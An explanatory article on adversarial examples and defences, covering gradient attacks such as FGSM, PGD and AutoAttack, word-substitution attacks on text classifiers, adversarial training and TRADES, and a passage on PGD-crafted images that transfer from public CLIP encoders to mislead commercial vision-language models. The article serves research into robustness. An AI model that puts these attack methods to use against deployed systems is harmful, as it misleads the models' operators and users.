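# Defences against adversarial examples in vision and language models, and why multimodal robustness has been studied less

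## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as a defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, without changing what the input means to a person. In the usual example, an attacker shifts the pixels of a photograph by a few steps on their 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now outputs "ostrich". A defence is any method that keeps a model's answers correct when an attacker may have altered its inputs. Researchers have proposed defences for images and for text since the mid-2010s, mostly in separate lines of work, because a pixel's value can be changed by a tiny amount and a word can't.

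The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a label they had chosen, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and every sample they tried. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right when random noise had made them hardly readable, but it got none right after much smaller changes tailored to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces research on attacking learning systems back to 2004, though the field became large only with the deep networks of the 2010s. Attacks on text soon followed those on images. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a classifier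 of film reviews and had to replace whole words, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.

### Three kinds of model

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier applies layers of arithmetic to turn these numbers into one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Because the arithmetic is differentiable, anyone who has the model can compute how much the output would change if any one of the input numbers changed slightly. The list of these sensitivities, one per input number, is called the gradient. An attacker can use it to adjust the picture, much as training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights.

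A text classifier needs an extra first step to turn words into numbers. In the film-review model that Papernot and colleagues attacked, a dictionary maps each of 10,000 common words to an integer, and a table maps each integer to a row of 128 numbers, the word's embedding vector. A recurrent network, which works through a sequence one word at a time, processes the vectors, the next layer averages the results, and a final layer outputs the probability that the review is positive. Gradients can be computed from the output back to the embedding vectors, but they can't be used directly to alter the text, because the table has a fixed number of rows and no word lies between two of them.

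A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, describes one of the simplest designs. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and outputs a vector for each. The encoder is CLIP, trained jointly with a text encoder so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. A projection layer, here a single matrix W, converts the image vectors Z into vectors H = W·Z of the same width as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the embedded question as one sequence. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) still uses these three parts, with a current language model, GLM-5.2, and a small network in place of the matrix. According to *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the most popular image encoders are CLIP,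 SigLIP and InternViT, and the encoder holds only a small share of the model's parameters.

A language model represents each word as one of the vectors in its embedding table, but a projected image patch can be any vector in the same space. Images therefore give an attacker a continuous input to a model whose text input is discrete.

### The attack as a sum to maximise

Take a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a loss L, the quantity that training pushes down and that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a limit:

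maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget. Every pixel value in the altered picture must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if y no longer has the highest score. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem as a search for the smallest change that causes an error. Both versions are still in use, but researchers now normally compare defences under a fixed budget.

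Researchers usually measure the size of the change to an image with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the overall change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly across many. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of 186 robust image classifiers, lists the customary budgets: 8/255 in the L-infinity norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the L-infinity norm for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

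These numbers are conventions, and neither norm measures what a person notices. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel doesn't change its content but counts as a large change under both. Carlini and colleagues call the approach "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a precise limit makes progress measurable and that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. However, a model that withstands attacks limited to 8/255 may still fail against a sticker or a rotation.

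### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε raises the score most by increasing each input that has a positive weight by ε and decreasing each input that has a negative weight by ε. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

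For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, that comes to

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A single input contributes only about 0.0003. Together, the inputs move the score by almost a whole point, enough to flip any decision with a smaller margin. Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01 and each input changes in a random direction, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. With the same weights, an L2 budget of 0.5 would let the attacker shift the score by about 0.28, which is one reason why robustness figures under different norms are not comparable. The L-infinity effect also grows with the number of inputs under a fixed budget, so an attacker can shift the score further on a larger image, provided the weights do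 not shrink to match.

The sum above shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. It is exact for linear models, but it is probably not a complete explanation for deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for it to apply, because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that an ordinary input and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one.

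### From one step to AutoAttack

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues drew from this picture works on deep networks whatever one makes of the explanation. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, the attack made one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The digits are almost purely black and white, and people still read them without difficulty at this budget, although it is about eight times as large as 8/255.

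One large step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point if a step has carried it outside the budget. For the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

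Testing a model only with PGD can overstate its robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual loss function. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then makes no progress, and the model appears robust. In their experiment, dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made PGD work again.

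Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with 5,000 queries to the model per image. A model is counted as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components, and for all but one they measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported. *VanillaBench* still describes AutoAttack as a widely accepted standard in 2026.

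Papers report a defence's results as two numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack within the budget, because a better attack could succeed on inputs where the tested attacks failed.

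### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, and must either query the model and observe its answers or build the attack on another model and hope it carries over. Adversarial examples often do carry over, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer makes adversarial examples a practical problem because anyone can download a public model and build attacks on it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public CLIP encoders, altering pictures until their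 vectors resembled those of a chosen image or phrase. The pictures then misled commercial vision-language models whose weights are private.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls white-box access the most common setting for evaluation, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Transfer attacks, which a black-box attacker can use, are generally weaker than direct ones. White-box testing also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Under this rule, a defence may keep a small secret that its owner can easily replace, such as a freshly drawn random number, but it must not rely on its method staying secret.

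An attacker who knows a model's weights may still use them badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs against a specific defence after it has been fully specified. If the defence makes gradients useless, an adaptive attacker stops relying on them or finds a substitute. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein themselves offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, so a defence that scores well on it should still face closer scrutiny.

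### Words have no small changes

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can change an input slightly. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two problems with doing this to text. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot follow a gradient through discrete symbols. Papernot and colleagues got around the second problem by computing the gradient at the embedding vector and then choosing the dictionary word that best matched its direction. Their attack changed about 9 words in an average review of 71 words and made the classifier wrong on every review in its training set. But any reader would notice the change in one review, which began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" where the original had "I".

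Later attackers restricted themselves to substitutes that should preserve the meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn to find which matter most to the prediction. For each important word, it collects up to 50 others with nearby embedding vectors, then discards any that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate sentence encoder, change the whole sentence too much. If one of the remaining words flips the prediction, TextFooler uses it. Otherwise, it uses the one that most weakens the prediction and moves on to the next important word. The budget here is a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences, whereas for images it was a maximum distance.

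An attacker who substitutes words has to search through combinations. Ten words with 50 substitutes each allow about 10¹⁷ sentences, too many to try them all, and because words are discrete, the attacker can't change them gradually by following a gradient. Other attackers misspell words, paraphrase whole sentences or add new ones. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, note that a spell-checker easily catches the misspellings.

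It is harder to settle who decides whether altered text has kept its meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four kinds of constraint on altered text: it should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original at the level of characters, and not look suspicious to a reader. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. They then asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether altered reviews still meant the same, with 4 standing for "agree". Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by a rival attack averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error.

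When Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the success rate of the same search fell from over 80% to under 20%. Real adversarial examples remained, including one in which changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned a negative prediction positive. Robust accuracy for text depends heavily on how strictly the attacker has to preserve the meaning, and there is no comparable dependence for images at a fixed budget. Two robust accuracy figures for text are therefore comparable only if they were measured under the same rules.

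### What counts as a defence

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. Designers must state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Without this statement, either no experiment could refute their claim or any experiment could. If they claim robustness only to changes up to a certain L2 length, an attack under a different norm does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical value. Designers must also make a serious attempt to defeat their own defence within the stated limits. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence to be of very limited use.

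Four families of defence recur for both images and text. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Purification processes the input before the model receives it, to remove whatever an attacker has added. Detection tries to recognise altered inputs and reject them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter the prediction.

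The families can overlap, and surveys sort them differently. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) group them by stage, with adversarial training at training time and both detection and purification when the model is used. Goyal and colleagues place the detection and correction of altered words together under "perturbation control". Certification is the only one of the four whose claim of robustness does not rest on failed attacks. Testing cannot cover every possible attack, because changing each colour value in a single CIFAR-10 picture by up to eight steps in either direction allows around 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images.

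## How does adversarial training protect image classifiers, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training picture and trains the network to give the altered picture its original label. Designers can't train a classifier on every image that a budget of 8/255 permits, so they use the worst one they can find. *VanillaBench* describes adversarial training as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences, and it has withstood strong attacks that broke many of its early rivals. It requires several times more computation during training and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

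### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues expressed the idea as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of permitted changes, such as all those that change no colour value by more than 8/255. The inner maximisation looks for the permitted change that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the loss from the attacked picture. Statisticians have studied such min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s, and researchers have since applied this formulation to word embeddings and vision-language models.

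If training brought the average close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those pictures, whichever attack produced it. Nobody gets that far on photographs, and nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and shift each one to a random point within the budget.
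2. Run seven PGD steps of 2/255 each from there, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting pictures with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

When a picture comes round again, the attack starts afresh, because the weights have changed in the meantime.

Step 3 treats the attacked picture as fixed, although different weights would have led the attack to produce a different picture. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a deep network, so the evidence that the shortcut works is experimental. In the runs of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

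They also found that robustness takes a larger network. A robust classifier has to keep every permitted change to each training picture on the right side of its decision boundary, not just the picture itself, and this requires a more complicated boundary. Small networks that learned to read handwritten digits well under ordinary training gave every digit the same label when the training included PGD.

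For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, but only to 86.0% on adversarial examples built using an ordinarily trained copy, so an attacker who has only an undefended model gains little.

### The price of the attack steps

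Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs both passes too, so training with K attack steps takes K + 1 pairs of passes per update, or eight for seven attack steps, while ordinary training takes one.

The true ratio is slightly lower, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation for training with a ten-step attack, using one forward pass as the unit. An ordinary update takes about 3 units. In adversarial training, the ten attack steps take 20, a pass over the unaltered pictures takes 1, and the final update takes 6 because their method uses both the altered and the unaltered pictures. The total of 27 is nine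 times the computation of an ordinary update. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

### TRADES

The fall from 95.2% to 87.3% in clean accuracy raised the question of whether designers could at least control the exchange. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity:

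robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term in the loss for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on a picture x and its output on the altered version x′. During training, the attack searches for the x′ whose output differs most from the output on x. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself both the difference and its gradient are zero. The second term does not use labels, so designers can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

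The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and raising it brings diminishing gains in robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a medium-sized network and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), a β of 0.1 gave a clean accuracy of 91.31% and a robust accuracy of 26.53% under PGD. Raising β to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points, to 81.72%, but increased robust accuracy by only 6, to 50.64%.

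Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. They divided a line into segments as long as the attack budget and gave them alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels is always right on unaltered points and always wrong under attack, since the opposite label is never further away than the budget. A classifier that ignores its input is right half the time in both conditions. But in this example a permitted change moves a point into the other class, whereas photographs of cats and trucks are normally much further apart than 8/255. On handwritten digits, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the trade-off depends at least partly on the task.

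### One-step training and its sudden collapse

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute uses a single attack step, the fast gradient sign method, and so takes about as long as two ordinary passes. Researchers had long dismissed it because networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it effective by starting the step from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, their network trained in 12 minutes and reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% under PGD. Without the random start, it reached 85.18% clean accuracy and zero under PGD.

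Wong and colleagues said the one-step method was as effective as PGD training, and it did match the published results of Mądry and colleagues, whose training had taken about 80 hours. But much of the speed-up came from general tricks such as lower-precision arithmetic. When Wong's team applied the same tricks to seven-step PGD training, it took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, almost five points more than the one-step method.

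Adversarial training with a one-step attack can fail abruptly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a network through one-step training without a random start. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. At the same time, its accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing only with the attack used in training would have missed the failure.

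Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse by noting that the one-step attack finds the worst permitted change only if the gradient is the same throughout the box. Early in training this is nearly true, and the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under the one-step attack. But training can also lower the one-step loss by bending the loss surface sharply around each picture, so that the single step reaches a harmless point while worse ones remain nearby. They measured the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point in its box, and found that the two began to point in different directions just when the robustness vanished. Even a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters could collapse in this way.

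Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change in ten-step PGD training to the extreme corners of the box, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training. They argued instead that the random start helps because it makes the average change smaller. A one-step attack with no randomness and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 did almost as well as the random start, with 45.35% against 45.60%. A smaller change delays the collapse in robust accuracy but does not prevent it. In their experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar delay over time, with the collapse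 moving from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse at larger perturbation budgets too and made one-step training nearly as robust as ten-step PGD, but it required some extra computation.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue instead that a mismatch between the directions of the one-step attack and the gradient causes the collapse. The attack moves every colour value by the full budget, including those with almost no gradient, so its direction is very different from the gradient's when the gradient is concentrated in a few values. Their method measures this concentration during training and chooses a norm between L2 and L-infinity to suit it, which prevented the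 collapse without noise or penalties. This gives their account some support, but moving away from the L-infinity norm also makes the changes shorter, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown to help.

### More pictures and larger networks

Since 2020, much of the improvement in robust accuracy has come with more training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photograph in a hundred classes) have only 50,000 training pictures each, so researchers use generative models to produce millions more. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Three of its CIFAR-100 entries share one architecture, WideResNet-70-16. The entry from 2020 used no extra pictures and has a robust accuracy of 30.03%. One from 2021 used a million synthetic pictures and has 34.64%, and one from 2023 used 50 million and has 42.67%. Clean accuracy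 also rose, from 60.86% to 75.22%. The training recipes changed between the three entries too, so these gains can't be attributed to the extra pictures alone.

Bartoldson and colleagues separated the factors more carefully. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

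N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES). B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, beat it by about a point. The largest network, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the earlier record. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The same method of estimation gives about 4 × 10²² for Llama 7B, a general-purpose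 language model with 6.7 billion parameters, so this classifier of thumbnail pictures used a few per cent as much computation.

### Where the results stand

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares the clean accuracy of the 186 models listed on RobustBench with that of ordinary models, measuring the gaps in percentage points.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Mean gap to a matched ordinary model | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
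|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The matched gap is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. It is still not a controlled comparison. The ordinary accuracies come from published results, and for 94 of the models no figure existed for the same architecture, so *VanillaBench* substitutes one from a related architecture. Without the substitutes, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure includes no substitutes. Many of the leading robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images, while most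 of the ordinary models did not, so the gap would probably be larger if both had the same data.

Averages over models going back to 2018 understate what is possible now. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The robust model therefore gets about one in 16 unaltered images wrong, compared with one in 200 for the ordinary model, and an attacker who can make changes of up to 8/255 would still succeed on about a quarter of images.

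Even the 75.28% may be too high. It belongs to a network with an added component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. RobustBench lists another MeanSparse model, for CIFAR-100, built by adding the component to the WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic pictures. It scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, two points more than the original network. But RobustBench also reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each model. This is 42.25% for the MeanSparse model, after an attack that used a smooth stand-in for the added component when computing gradients, and 42.66% for the original network, so by this measure the improvement disappears. The 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues is the safer benchmark for CIFAR-10 because it is an ordinary WideResNet with no added component of this kind.

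The same caution applies to newer add-ons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses ten-step PGD training or TRADES, but adds a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, the module raised a small network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, which is a better test, accuracy rose from 44.28% to 47.28%, less than a third of the gain measured with PGD.

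### Is the benchmark itself at fault?

CIFAR-10 is one of the simplest photograph datasets, yet after more than a decade of work the best robust accuracy on it is still about 75%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that with present methods, unlimited computation and perfect synthetic pictures, robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. Coming close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

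They suspected that the missing 10% had to do with the pictures. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures after AutoAttack, and they showed those 2,629 to three people and to GPT-4. The people classified about 64% correctly on average. If they classified all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

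Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An invalid picture is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, because its meaning to a person has changed. This happens at 8/255 because the network is already fairly robust. To fool it, an attacker has to alter the shapes and textures that people also rely on, rather than make the changes meaningless to people that can fool an ordinary network.

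Of the 26 points their network falls short of a perfect score, about 7 come from invalid pictures and 19 from real mistakes. Without the invalid pictures, its score would be 79.49%. These numbers are rough. All three people were members of the research team, and they also misread some of the unaltered pictures, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Nobody designed the pictures to fool people, so 90.46% does not measure how robust human vision is. The 90% ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond any network trained so far, and it applies to one family of architectures, one training method and one set of very small pictures. A better training method could have a different ceiling. Still, the study gives good reason not to expect 100% on this benchmark.

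### Noise that a network takes for a cat

Invalid pictures can't explain the other 19 points. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the images that a network accepts as members of a class. For the class "cat", they consider the set of all possible images to which the network assigns "cat" with a probability above 0.9. To draw a sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then ask in how many directions the samples vary, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

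(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. The ratio is 100 if the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest, and 1 if they vary in only one direction.

For the real photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, the ratio is about 10, and a second estimation method gives about 20. For an ordinary network's set, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's figure is over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. Most of the samples from the network's sets look like pure noise to a person. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between the network's categories and human ones an "exponential misalignment". They argue that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the set of "cat" images extends in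 almost every direction, then any picture of a dog is close to some image in that set.

In tests of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust networks had sets of lower dimension that lay further from a random starting image. The dimension was still about 250 in the most robust networks, though it was around 80 to 140 for a few classes, where some samples began to look recognisably like horses, dogs and deer.

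They found the same pattern in CLIP, the image encoder used in many vision-language models. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they collected images whose vectors had a similarity of at least 0.6 to the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The set of these images had a dimension of over 135,000 out of 150,528. The dimension was just as high for a string of random letters, which no photograph depicts. Real photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a matching phrase, so the set leaves out practically every real bedroom. The result shows how much noise CLIP places closer to a phrase than any ordinary photograph, which an attacker can exploit. It is weak evidence about the images CLIP handles in normal use.

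None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional sets, so the study shows a correlation. Training that makes a network robust may reduce the dimension as a side effect. The link is also weaker in the middle of the robustness range. One network, trained with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its set for frogs still has a dimension of 3,016, hardly lower than for a network with no robustness.

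The measured dimension also depends on how the images are sampled. Each set has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a tiny change to any pixel still leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread, and samples that begin as noise in all directions may keep some of that spread. The paper's simplified calculation replaces the real sets with ellipsoids. In it, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension grows. An attacker who changes every colour value by 8/255 moves the image a squared distance of only about 3. The calculation supports the direction of the argument but does not by itself show that an attacker could reach the sets.

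The two studies also disagree about whether the changes that fool networks fool people. Salvatore and colleagues write that they do not, while Bartoldson and colleagues found that over a quarter of the changes that fooled their best network also fooled people. The two accounts of the rest of the gap are compatible. A decisive test would be to train a network specifically for low-dimensional sets and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

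### Other budgets and other kinds of change

Everything so far assumes that the attacker keeps to the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks at other budgets. Their handwritten-digit network, trained at 0.3, did as well or better at smaller budgets, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after 0.3. This follows from the training objective, which contains no term for perturbations outside S.

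Models can be trained for a larger perturbation budget, but this lowers accuracy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, ten-step PGD training gave a robust accuracy of about 50% when they trained and tested at 8/255, and 30.65% at 16/255.

Robustness under one norm also carries over poorly to another. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a total change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. That L2 budget, however, lets a single colour value change by half its range, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit. Each budget therefore permits changes that a network trained on the other has not been trained to resist. Mehouachi and Jabari found that networks trained under the L2 norm avoided catastrophic overfitting but had only limited resistance to L-infinity attacks. Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept good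 accuracy under large L2 changes, but they measured this only with PGD, which can overstate robustness.

Designers can include several kinds of change in S, and some have trained networks this way. But they then have to solve a harder inner problem at every update, and they still have to know in advance what an attacker will try. Adversarial training also doesn't reliably protect against accidental changes, such as different weather or a different camera. According to the studies that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite, adversarially trained networks perform better than ordinary ones under some of these changes and worse under others.

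## Can an altered image be cleaned or detected before it is classified?

Many researchers have tried to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training by adding a step before an unchanged classifier. This step either cleans the image to remove the effect of the attacker's changes or rejects the image if it looks altered. Most of these defences did well in their designers' own tests but much worse once somebody attacked the added step and the classifier together.

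### Compression, blurring and random changes

JPEG compression is one of the simplest ways to clean a picture. It splits the picture into small blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. An attacker's changes are often faint and fine-grained, so the rounding can erase much of them. Blurring has a similar effect. Other defences add random noise or resize the picture by a random amount, because changes tuned to exact pixel values and positions may then stop working.

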